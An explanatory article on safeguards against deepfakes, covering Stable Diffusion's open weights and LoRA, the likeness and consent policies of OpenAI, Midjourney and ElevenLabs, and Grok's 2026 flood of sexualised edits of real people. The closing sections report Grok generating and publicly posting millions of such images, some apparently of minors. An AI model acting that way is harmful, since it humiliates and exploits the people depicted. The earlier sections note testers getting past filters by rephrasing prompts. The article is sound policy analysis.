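# AI developer safeguards against deepfakes and the problem of open-weight image models

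## Stable Diffusion and what publishing the weights changed

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI that appears to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Deepfakes are used in political hoaxes, fraud and pornography. Sexual deepfakes are one kind of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without their consent. Sexual imagery of minors is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that includes AI-made imagery where the law covers it. Developers of image and voice generators have built safeguards against all of these. Most of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the model, but since August 2022 anyone with a good graphics card has been able to run a capable image model at home.

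Before Stable Diffusion, the best-known image generators, such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2, were hosted services. They ran on their providers' servers, and every request passed through the provider. On 22 August 2022, the London start-up Stability AI and a group of researchers at LMU Munich published Stable Diffusion's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify is called an open-weight model.

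Before the public release, the researchers gave the weights only to academics who asked, on terms that forbade passing them on. Esser's (2022) *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, the code update that made the release official, replaced those terms with a permissive licence. The model needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory and made a picture in a few seconds on consumer hardware, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Stability AI also offered the same model through a hosted service, DreamStudio. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), an English High Court judgment in a copyright and trade mark dispute, cites press figures from October 2022 of more than 200,000 downloads of the open version and 1.5 million DreamStudio users who had made over 170 million images.

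### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting with noise (random values) and removing it a little at a time. The design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

In training, the software takes a captioned image from the internet, compresses it into a smaller grid of numbers, and adds a random amount of noise. A neural network then has to predict the noise. Write ε for the noise, z for the noisy compressed image, t for the noise level and y for the caption. Training adjusts the weights θ to make this error small on average:

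‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, y)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. After enough captioned images the network can tell noise from picture, and can do so differently depending on the words.

Generation runs the process the other way:

1. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into lists of numbers.
2. The program starts from a compressed image that is pure noise.
3. The network predicts the noise in it, given the prompt, and the program removes part of what the network predicted. Layers known as cross-attention bring the text in here, by weighing each part of the prompt against each part of the picture.
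4. Step 3 repeats, 50 times by default in the script that came with version 1.
5. A decoder expands the result into ordinary pixels.

Generation can start from pure noise or from a user's own picture with noise added (High Court of Justice, *Glossary of Terms*, 2025), so the same process can alter a photograph of a real person.

The main contribution of Rombach and colleagues was a diffusion model that works on compressed images. Earlier diffusion models worked on every pixel, which made them slow and expensive to run. Compression lowered the cost enough that people without a data centre could use the weights once they were published.

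The High Court of Justice accepted expert evidence that the weights of Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 to 1.4 came to 3.44 gigabytes, against about 220 terabytes for LAION-5B, the web-scraped collection of images and captions from which the training data came. The file is far too small to contain the pictures. It holds statistical patterns that link words to appearances, although the experts agreed that such a model can memorise individual images, mostly ones that recur in the training data. A developer who later wants to remove some of the training images therefore cannot do so by deleting picture files from the finished model.

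### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can add safeguards in five places. It can leave some material, such as sexual images, out of the training data. It can change the model, through further training or changes to the text encoder, so that the finished weights produce forbidden pictures badly or not at all. It can check prompts and uploaded photos before the model runs, and it can check outputs before the user sees them. A classifier, a separate model that sorts prompts or images into allowed and disallowed, usually does both checks. Finally, the developer can verify users, record their requests, and ban accounts.

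A company that hosts its model can use all five and change them later. For example, in the Getty case, Stability AI blocked the prompts that Getty Images said had produced infringing pictures. Getty then dropped that part of its claim because the block had given it most of what it wanted.

Once the weights are public, the developer's choices about training data and behaviour remain in every copy of the file, at least until somebody trains the model further. The other three safeguards work only if people use the model through the developer. When someone runs it on a private computer, the company receives no prompts or photos and has no account to close. Stable Diffusion came with an image filter, but it was a separate component that users could leave out. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study of models that people share online, gives this as the reason filters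 so often fail with open models.

Publication is also hard to reverse. A provider can replace a hosted model for all its users at once or, as a commentary from the University of Surrey points out, switch a capability off in one region. Stable Diffusion's licence reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and included a request that users make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the software runs offline, so no one had a way to exercise that right.

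A business that builds a website on open weights can still run its own checks, as any other provider can. The gap in safeguards comes from people who run the model themselves and businesses that choose not to check.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Anyone with the published weights can change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. This weakens what would otherwise be a fairly strong defence, the developer's choices about training data and behaviour. Within a week of the release, Parmy Olson noted in a footnote to a column in the Taipei Times (2022) that someone with a large collection of photographs of Donald Trump could retrain the model to depict Trump, or anyone else, much more accurately.

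Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and leaves a second file as large as the first. A cheaper method already existed for language models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Most of a neural network's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For one such matrix W, the adapted version is

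W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. The product BA is the same size as W, so the two can be added, but training changes only the entries of B and A.

A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has 1,048,576 numbers, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. At rank 16, B and A have 1,024 × 16 = 16,384 numbers each, for a total of 32,768, or about 3% of the original.

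However, BA can represent only changes with a simple structure. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a trained model requires little more than that, and in their tests on language models LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning, sometimes better. The same hypothesis is plausible for pictures of a person, because a general image model can already produce skin, hair, lighting and posture, and one more face is a modest addition.

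The add-on file contains only B and A, so it is tiny compared with the model. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adaptations and their shared base model took up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Training also needs much less memory, because the computer no longer has to keep working data for weights that never change. Subtracting BA restores the original model, which can then take a different add-on. Somebody who already has Stable Diffusion can thus collect add-ons from strangers with very little storage or effort.

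A likeness model is a fine-tuned model or LoRA made to reproduce one real person's appearance. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 of them on public download pages and report that a consumer-grade computer can produce one in about 15 minutes. This weakens training-data filtering in particular, because even if a developer keeps a private individual's photographs out of the training set (in most cases they were never in it), a stranger can supply them afterwards. But a LoRA does nothing without the base weights, so a company that keeps its weights private also decides whether its users can attach one.

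### The case Stability AI made

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and its chief executive at the time, answered the objections in public. In the interview for Olson's Taipei Times column, he said that control of such models should not rest with "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". He thought that fake images were coming anyway and that people would learn to stop trusting pictures. He expected 99 percent of users to have good intentions. Sifted quotes his response to reports that people were using the model for pornography and deepfakes: "a percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity". The benefit to weigh against this misuse was access for people in countries such as India and Thailand, who would otherwise depend on private companies' gated models.

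The claim that fakes were coming anyway has some force, and Olson partly accepted that someone else would have released such a model if Stability AI had not. The point about trust is weaker than it looks because it deals with deception, and a sexual deepfake can humiliate its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake. The 99 percent figure is not very reassuring either, since one percent of the first 200,000 downloads is 2,000 copies, each able to produce any number of images.

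By 2023 the company was making its case to the US Congress. Mostaque (2023) addressed a Senate subcommittee in *The Importance of Open Models for Transparency, Competition, and Resilience in AI*. Stability AI's *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), written for the House, compared image models to paintbrushes and Photoshop, tools with which "the user ultimately determines the content and usage of any generated material". Olson had responded to the Photoshop comparison the year before, arguing that Photoshop may make a better fake but takes far more skill to use.

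Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described ethical and legal use as "your responsibility", which left the licence to set the limits. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that licences in this family, which includes Stable Diffusion's CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, combine free reuse with limits on behaviour. Users may copy, modify and sell the model, but may not use it to break the law, exploit minors, spread verifiably false content to harm others, defame or harass. The listed restrictions don't mention sexual images of adults or require the consent of the person in the picture. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must also pass on the restrictions.

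In a critique of this type of licence, Mitchell (2023) grants that terms can be worthwhile even if they don't always work, but notes that some people never read them, that lawyers cost money, and that a lawsuit can recover only what the offender has. With deepfakes, the breach may also happen on a private computer and never be discovered, in which case nobody can sue. The terms are more likely to work against companies that offer the model or its variants to the public, because those companies are visible and have something to lose.

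### What changed after version 1

Stability AI released version 2.0, its first big revision of Stable Diffusion, on 24 November 2022, three months after the original. The company trained a new model from scratch, replaced the text encoder, and filtered the training images using an adult-content detector with a cautious cut-off of 0.1. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reported that sexual images had become harder to make because of the filtered data, and pictures of celebrities because of the way the new version encoded text. Mostaque gave child safety as the reason for the filtering. A model that has learned what both children and pornography look like can combine them, so one of the two had to be removed from the training data.

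Many users were angry. Creative Bloq collected their complaints, which included charges of censorship and one user's comment that "They have nerfed the model." According to The Decoder, Mostaque replied in part that people who wanted sexual content could fine-tune the model to add it. That was true, but in saying so he conceded that filtering the training data guarantees little once the weights are public.

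Users also complained that version 2.0 was worse at drawing people, because the detector had removed many harmless photographs of them from the training data. Two weeks after that release, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced a looser setting that still removed adult material: "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters." The company made 2.1 by fine-tuning 2.0, a technique also available to everyone else.

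Later safeguards depend more on Stability AI hosting the models itself. The company put version 1.6 on its own platform in late 2023 and has never published the weights. In an interview with OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open technology, it listed its protections as filtered training data, filters on prompts and outputs, and labels for images generated on its platform. Of these, only the training data filtering still has an effect once a model is downloaded. In its newer Stability AI Community License, the company also restricts use and asks those who pass a model on to display its name. Disclosure has decreased, as the documentation for the XL models of 2023, unlike that for versions 1 and 2, does not mention adult content in the training data.

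Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion are still available and widely used. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*, a review by a non-profit that rates technology for families, describes offenders using the model to make CSAM, in some cases thousands of images each. It adds that developers can remove the protections that Stability AI introduced in July 2023, or build on an earlier release. In early 2025 the most popular open-weight image models were the Stable Diffusion family and Flux, which Black Forest Labs had released in August 2024. Hawkins and colleagues put the main Flux model at 1.1 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more than 3 million, although it dates from October 2022, the month before Stability AI released its first model with filtered training data.

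## How OpenAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs limit copies of real people

A company that hosts its own generator can check every request, but it must first decide which pictures and voices of real people to allow. OpenAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs have tried blocking a list of people, letting people opt out, and asking for proof of consent. All three also ban deceptive uses, whoever the subject is.

### OpenAI's change of policy on public figures

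OpenAI designed DALL-E 3, its October 2023 image model, not to produce public figures. In an early trial of more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images had contained public figures, including some that nobody had requested by name, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT refuse such requests, blocking listed names, and removing names from prompts. In OpenAI's own tests, none of 500 prompts that asked for public figures by name produced one, while 0.7 percent of attempts succeeded when prompts only hinted at one ("a famous pop star"), according to The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*. Testers whom OpenAI had asked to attack the system still found phrasings that got past it. In January 2024 the company promised guardrails "to decline requests that ask for image generation of real people, including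 candidates", as quoted in Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*.

OpenAI reversed this policy in March 2025, when it built image generation into GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new policy, set out in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), let users depict adult public figures as long as the image broke no other rule, such as those on erotic, hateful or violent images. Public figures could opt out.

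Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the company's policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang wanted the rules to apply equally to everyone and did not want OpenAI's staff to decide who was "important enough" for protection. An opt-out list would let people decide for themselves. Jang also argued that companies tend to overlook what is lost when a model refuses, and that small everyday benefits, such as a good joke, should not have to be justified against hypothetical worst cases.

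The main objection to an opt-out is that the person depicted has to learn of the policy, find out how to object, and do so before any harm is done. This favours people with staff to watch for such things, even though the rule is the same for everyone. UTS (2025), a comment from the University of Technology Sydney two weeks after the launch, described large numbers of generated likenesses of public figures and remarked that Australian politicians had apparently either chosen not to opt out or not known that they could.

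Private people present a different problem, which a reader raised in a comment under Jang's post by asking about "normal" figures. An image model can draw a president from a name alone, but it usually cannot draw a particular schoolteacher's likeness until somebody uploads a photograph. Blocking the teacher's name would therefore achieve nothing.

OpenAI relies on rules about consent. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, guidance from July 2025, forbids users to edit images of any real person without that person's explicit consent. The *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, are narrower. They ban using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which seems to allow an obvious cartoon of a neighbour. Separate clauses ban non-consensual intimate content, harassment and impersonation. But OpenAI mostly trusts users to have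 consent. Its two 2026 system cards for image models describe no step that verifies the consent of a person in an uploaded photo.

OpenAI is stricter about images of children. At the launch in March 2025, it did not allow edits to realistic photographs of minors and tried to block realistic pictures of public figures under 18. A classifier sorted uploads into realistic adults, realistic children and everything else. In a test on close to 4,000 images, it recognised 97 percent of the realistic children, but about a fifth of the images it labelled as children were something else. OpenAI had deliberately tuned it to err in this direction. Other software compares uploads with known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI bans the accounts responsible for confirmed matches and reports the material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

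### One request through OpenAI's filters

OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) explains, in order, the checks that apply when, for example, a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version.

1. Safety classifiers judge the request before it reaches the image model. One as plain as this should end here, with a refusal.
2. If the wording is vague enough to pass, a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its policies, checks the text and the photograph. It can stop the job before any new picture exists.
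3. The image model makes the picture. In thinking mode, where ChatGPT reasons about the request before drawing, it often turns a forbidden request into a harmless picture.
4. The reasoning model from step 2 inspects the finished picture and blocks it if it breaks the rules. Only then does the user see anything.

OpenAI tested this system with prompts it wrote to produce all kinds of forbidden images, not just deepfakes. An automated grader judged each result ten times to decide whether it broke the rules.

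| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

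In both instant and thinking mode, slightly less than 1 percent of all images were bad ones that the checks missed. Thinking mode produced far fewer bad images, but the checks missed a larger share of them. Checking images also appears to do more good than checking prompts, since in instant mode the prompt check caught only 60 bad images that the image check would have missed.

In September 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 and added a check that considers an uploaded image and the requested edit together. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), 1.09 percent of hostile prompts to Sunburst, one version of the model, resulted in the user seeing a forbidden image, compared with 1.64 percent for Images 2.0. For sexual prompts, the rate fell from 2.07 to 0.52 percent. Neither drop was statistically significant.

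The filters stopped 89.1 percent of the sexual prompts, and Sunburst answered another 10.4 percent with an acceptable picture. Among political prompts, 90.4 percent led to an acceptable picture. Protection against sexual deepfakes therefore seems to depend almost entirely on checks that run on OpenAI's servers, which would not apply if someone ran the same weights on their own computer.

Even a low failure rate can produce many forbidden images when usage is high. Users make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows what share of those come from prompts like the ones in the test. If it were one in ten thousand, for illustration, a failure rate of 1.09 percent would mean about 3,300 forbidden images a week.

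Outside tests have more mixed results, partly because they measure something else. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research group, asked six generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. GPT-4o's generator complied for about half of them. In 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested generators with false stories about election fraud in the spring and again in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported that only one of the six companies had made real safety improvements between the tests. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) credits OpenAI with those improvements. In the spring, ChatGPT's fast mode removed a "fictional" watermark from a fake government memo on request, although a slower mode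 refused. By October the fast mode drew the memo as a cartoon, and the slower mode still refused.

*Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), published the same month by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that OpenAI's new generator made images supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) found that the generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders. OpenAI's own failure rate for political prompts was 0.35 percent. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of failure. OpenAI counts images that break its policy, while NewsGuard counts images that could support a known falsehood. A company that allows images of public figures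 by default will produce many that count as failures only by NewsGuard's standard.

### Consent in Sora

OpenAI chose nearly the opposite policy for video. Users of Sora, the video app it launched in autumn 2025, could record their own face and voice as a "cameo", later renamed a "character", and choose who else might use it. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, they could withdraw permission at any time, and the app was supposed to block public figures who had not taken part.

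The block did not stop users from making videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. After Cranston complained, OpenAI issued a joint statement with him, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies about stronger protection, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). The block did not cover dead people at first, and Michigan Public (2025) listed fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X. OpenAI stopped depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after King's estate objected. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), the company acknowledged free speech interests in showing historical figures but concluded that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over their likeness. That is hard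 to reconcile with OpenAI's March 2025 policy, which gave public figures that control only if they asked for it.

### Midjourney's rules and its election block

Midjourney, a small company with a popular image generator, has no general ban on pictures of public figures. Its *Community Guidelines*, as they stood in June 2026, ban images of real people, "famous or otherwise", that could be used to harass, defame or harm them. They also ban offensive or inflammatory images of public figures, all sexual images, and images meant to deceive people or influence an election. Most of these rules depend on what a picture is for, which software can't easily detect. For example, the rules allow a respectful portrait of a president but not its use in a campaign advertisement.

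Midjourney automatically blocks some prompts and uploads, and warns users that an input may be forbidden even if the filter accepts it. Moderators can warn, suspend or ban users. The company promises "especially strict action" against people who use its Editor, a tool for altering images, to sexualise real people.

Midjourney also blocked images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. David Holz, the chief executive, told users in March 2024 that it was time to "put some foots down on election-related stuff for a bit", O’Brien reported for the Associated Press in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*. When the agency asked for a picture of the two men shaking hands on a beach, Midjourney rejected the prompt, and a second attempt set off an abuse alert, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Trump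 and Biden Ahead of Election* (2024). Holz called the measure temporary. "I don’t really care about political speech", he said in the same session, which Nover also covered in *Midjourney quiets down politics*. Midjourney's 2026 guidelines keep the general ban on election images but name no politicians.

Earlier that month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, had published *Fake Image Factories*, which tested 40 prompts about the election on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. The tools produced election disinformation in 41 percent of cases, and Midjourney did worst, at 65 percent. All the tools were weak on prompts about voting, but only some on prompts about candidates. This limits what a block on two names could achieve, because a fake photograph of someone stuffing a ballot box doesn't have to show a famous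 person.

NewsGuard later compared image generators using 20 prompts based on false stories already circulating. Midjourney produced a usable fake for 9 of them, DALL-E for 2, and Grok, the generator on the social network X, for 16. The sample is small, but the gap between Midjourney and DALL-E is large and fits the difference in their policies at the time.

### ElevenLabs: listed voices and verified speakers

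ElevenLabs makes software that can copy a voice from a recording. It opened its cloning tool to the public in January 2023, and within weeks users of the message board 4chan were making fake recordings of celebrities saying racist and violent things. The company then limited cloning to paid accounts, so that it could connect each clone to at least a card number. In June it released a classifier that anyone could use to check whether a recording came from its software.

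Neither measure stopped the best-known misuse. In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire primary, voters received automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them to save their votes for November. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs...* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) describes the effort to trace the recording. ElevenLabs' classifier first gave it a 2 percent chance of having come from the company's software, because the telephone line had degraded the sound. Researchers at Pindrop, a voice-fraud company, removed the background noise and silences, cut the audio into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech generators. They concluded that ElevenLabs' software had almost certainly produced the recording. ElevenLabs' classifier then rated the cleaned version an 84 percent match.

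ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible, but only after voters had heard the message. Its rules at the time still allowed users to clone politicians' voices for clear parody. Mati Staniszewski, the chief executive, told the reporters that 99 percent of uses were positive, the same figure Emad Mostaque had given for Stable Diffusion.

ElevenLabs tightened its rules later that year. Its *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) announced a ban on imitating candidates and elected officials, and said that its "no-go voices" system blocked the voices of hundreds of political figures and celebrities. Since a clone starts from a recording rather than a typed name, the system has to recognise the voice itself. According to ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?*, it looks for new clones that sound close to a listed voice and makes them unusable, and the company is working to extend the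 safeguard to more languages. Users who keep trying to clone listed voices may lose their accounts.

Everyone who is not on the list depends on consent, which ElevenLabs checks more strictly for some products than for others. Professional Voice Cloning, which trains on long recordings to produce a very close copy, requires what ElevenLabs' *Safety* calls "technological verification", a check named voiceCAPTCHA. The user has to read a text from the screen aloud within a short time, and software compares that recording with the uploaded samples. If the voices don't match, the user can't have the clone. An old interview or voicemail is not enough, because the speaker has to be there to read the new text.

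Instant Voice Cloning needs only a short recording, and users confirm that they have the right to copy the voice by ticking a box, which a dishonest user can also do. It is also the more useful product for fraudsters, who rarely need a perfect copy to frighten someone's grandparents over a bad phone line.

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* compared products from six companies in 2025 and found that four lacked basic safeguards against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs was one of the four, along with Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, because its quick cloning tool had no technical check that the speaker had consented. Descript and Resemble AI did better. Consumer Reports wanted all six companies to add such a check. ElevenLabs already had one that would have met much of the criticism, but used it only in its more expensive product.

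### Whom each method leaves out

A block list is the easiest of the three methods to enforce, but it protects the fewest people. ElevenLabs' list of hundreds of names will include a president, but perhaps not a school board candidate, and certainly not most victims of sexual deepfakes or family-emergency scams. The list also blocks harmless satire of the people on it.

An opt-out could cover more people because anyone may ask, but it doesn't protect those who haven't heard of it. It protects the dead only if the company accepts requests from their families. It preserves the freedom to caricature powerful people who would never agree to it better than the other two methods do. That benefit makes the policy easier to defend for a prime minister than for an actor or a minor celebrity.

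Verified consent is the only one of the three that can protect a private person who has never heard of the company. But satirists would need permission from their targets, and people who have lost their voices, a group ElevenLabs serves, can't read a text aloud to prove who they are. It also works only when the user has to supply the likeness. A voice-cloning service needs a recording, so it can ask whose voice it is. An image or video model may have learned a celebrity's face in training, so there is no upload to check and the company has to recognise the face in the output, which OpenAI failed to do with Cranston in Sora.

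The methods would therefore work best together, with a block list or an opt-out for people the model can already imitate and proof of consent for anyone whose face or voice is uploaded. Neither OpenAI's image generator nor ElevenLabs' quick cloning tool requires that proof, probably for the sake of convenience. ElevenLabs writes that it wants "a seamless experience for legitimate users", and most people who upload a photograph have an innocent purpose. Requiring proof would mean a separate check for each person in a group photo, even for an edit as minor as brightening the sky.

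## Grok's image editing in 2026

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It runs on xAI's servers, so the company can check every request and picture, as OpenAI does. Even so, around the turn of 2026 Grok made a very large number of sexualised images of real people and posted them publicly on the social network X. X and xAI have belonged to the same group since March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over the group on 2 February 2026, and xAI is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

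### From Grok Imagine to the January blocks

The fullest official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (June 2026), a set of findings under the country's privacy law for businesses. It describes three ways to reach Grok's image tools. People could use xAI's separate app and website, or a chatbot inside X, and in both cases nobody else saw the picture unless the user shared a link. They could also tag @Grok, an account xAI operates on X, in a public thread, which would post the picture there as a reply.

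@Grok began making images in March 2025 and editing them about a month later. In July 2025 xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a new model that kept people's faces more recognisable when it altered photographs. In August xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website, and over the following months users increasingly asked @Grok to undress people, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms.

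On 23 and 24 December an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures across X, including those other people had posted. It took the user to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it back to X.

xAI and X Corp., the company that runs X, told the Commissioner that they learned on 28 December that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual images. On the same day @Grok posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. But most of the images came later. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From then until 8 January, @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for The New York Times.

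On 8 January xAI blocked @Grok from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and stopped users without a paid subscription from making any images through the account. xAI told the Commissioner that on 14 January it extended the block to the chatbot inside X and to its own app and website, including for paying users. But X said in its announcement, which DW quoted, that it would stop users on X from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

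### Why public replies made the harm worse

@Grok made and published a picture in one step, while most deepfake tools leave publishing to the user. Its reply appeared beneath the victim's own post, where the victim and their followers were likely to see it. Anyone reading the thread could see that the request had worked and try their own. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that no earlier "nudifying" tool had been as easy to use, as widely distributed or as closely tied to a large platform as Grok.

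xAI had not assessed the privacy risks of @Grok separately. It told the Commissioner that this was unnecessary because the account was only "an alternative means of access" to services that already existed. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that @Grok processed no new kinds of data but still thought it needed its own assessment, because everyone with access to the thread could see the result. That seems right. A nude deepfake in one person's private chat is bad enough, but it does much more damage in front of the victim's colleagues.

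### How many images Grok made

@Grok's replies were public, so outsiders could count them, which they can't do for OpenAI's or Midjourney's generators. AI Forensics published first, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), using a sample taken mostly before the surge. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in a set of 525,000 images and another to judge whether each image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand.

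| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 Dec – 8 Jan | 31 Dec – 8 Jan | 25 Dec – 1 Jan |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | about 20,000 |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | at least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | none |

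The Center's raw counts, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces, were 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 appeared to show children. Since the sample was 20,000 out of about 4.6 million, each sampled image stands for about 231:

12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million

101 × 231 ≈ 23,300

A different random sample would have given somewhat different numbers. For a rare category, the 95 percent margin of error on a count is about twice the count's square root, or about 20 for the 101 images of children in the sample. Multiplying the resulting range of 81 to 121 by 231 gives an estimate of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images of children in total. For all sexualised images, the margin is only about 1 percent, or some 30,000 images.

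The Center's definitions matter more than the sampling error. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It didn't examine the source photographs or the prompts, so, as The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* notes, it could not tell which images were edits of real photographs, whether the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people in them had consented. The 3 million figure is therefore not a count of non-consensual intimate imagery. The 23,000 figure is not a count of CSAM either, although Vergnolle (2026) treats it as a minimum count in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

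The estimates of 3 million and 1.8 million differ mostly in scope. The Independent reported that the Center's figure for women was almost 2 million, close to the Times estimate.

The best evidence on consent comes from AI Forensics, though it is indirect. AI Forensics also collected 50,000 requests to @Grok, and 95 percent of the posts that mentioned the account were replies to somebody else's post. About 83 percent of the people making requests appeared to be men, and 81 percent of the people shown in minimal attire appeared to be women. This doesn't establish how many of the pictures lacked consent, but probably few of the women had agreed. About 2 percent of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times the Center's share for children, but AI Forensics counted young people in any clothing and used an AI model to estimate their age.

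The companies provided little data of their own. X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing NCII or CSAM after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it could not reliably produce a figure for its app and website. The Commissioner took no position on the total, but concluded that such images had been on the companies' services, partly because neither company denied it.

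Both large estimates begin after 28 December. If they are even roughly right, Grok made well over a million sexualised images after the day xAI says it learned of the problem.

### What the safeguards lacked

xAI did have safeguards before December. Its rules banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. Classifiers checked prompts and outputs, in some cases for particular words such as "child", and other software looked for known CSAM. Each has an obvious gap here. A word filter can't tell that the person in a photograph is a child, and a list of known images won't include one that Grok has only just made. OpenAI's newer systems check the photograph and the request together for this reason.

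The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the companies had launched the image tools without properly assessing the risks. X Corp. had written a privacy assessment for Aurora, the image model that Grok used before Grok Imagine, but did not update it to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026. In its own assessment, xAI mentioned that people might use realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, partly because it limited what people could do without logging in and could ban users who misused Grok. Bans may be enough against a few determined offenders, but xAI had not considered that a large number of ordinary users might misuse Grok in the same way. Vergnolle also cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

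The Commissioner also criticised the companies' response. They started their crisis protocol on 28 December but introduced the first technical blocks more than ten days later. In its updated assessment, X Corp. nonetheless wrote that the incident "evidences the effectiveness" of that protocol.

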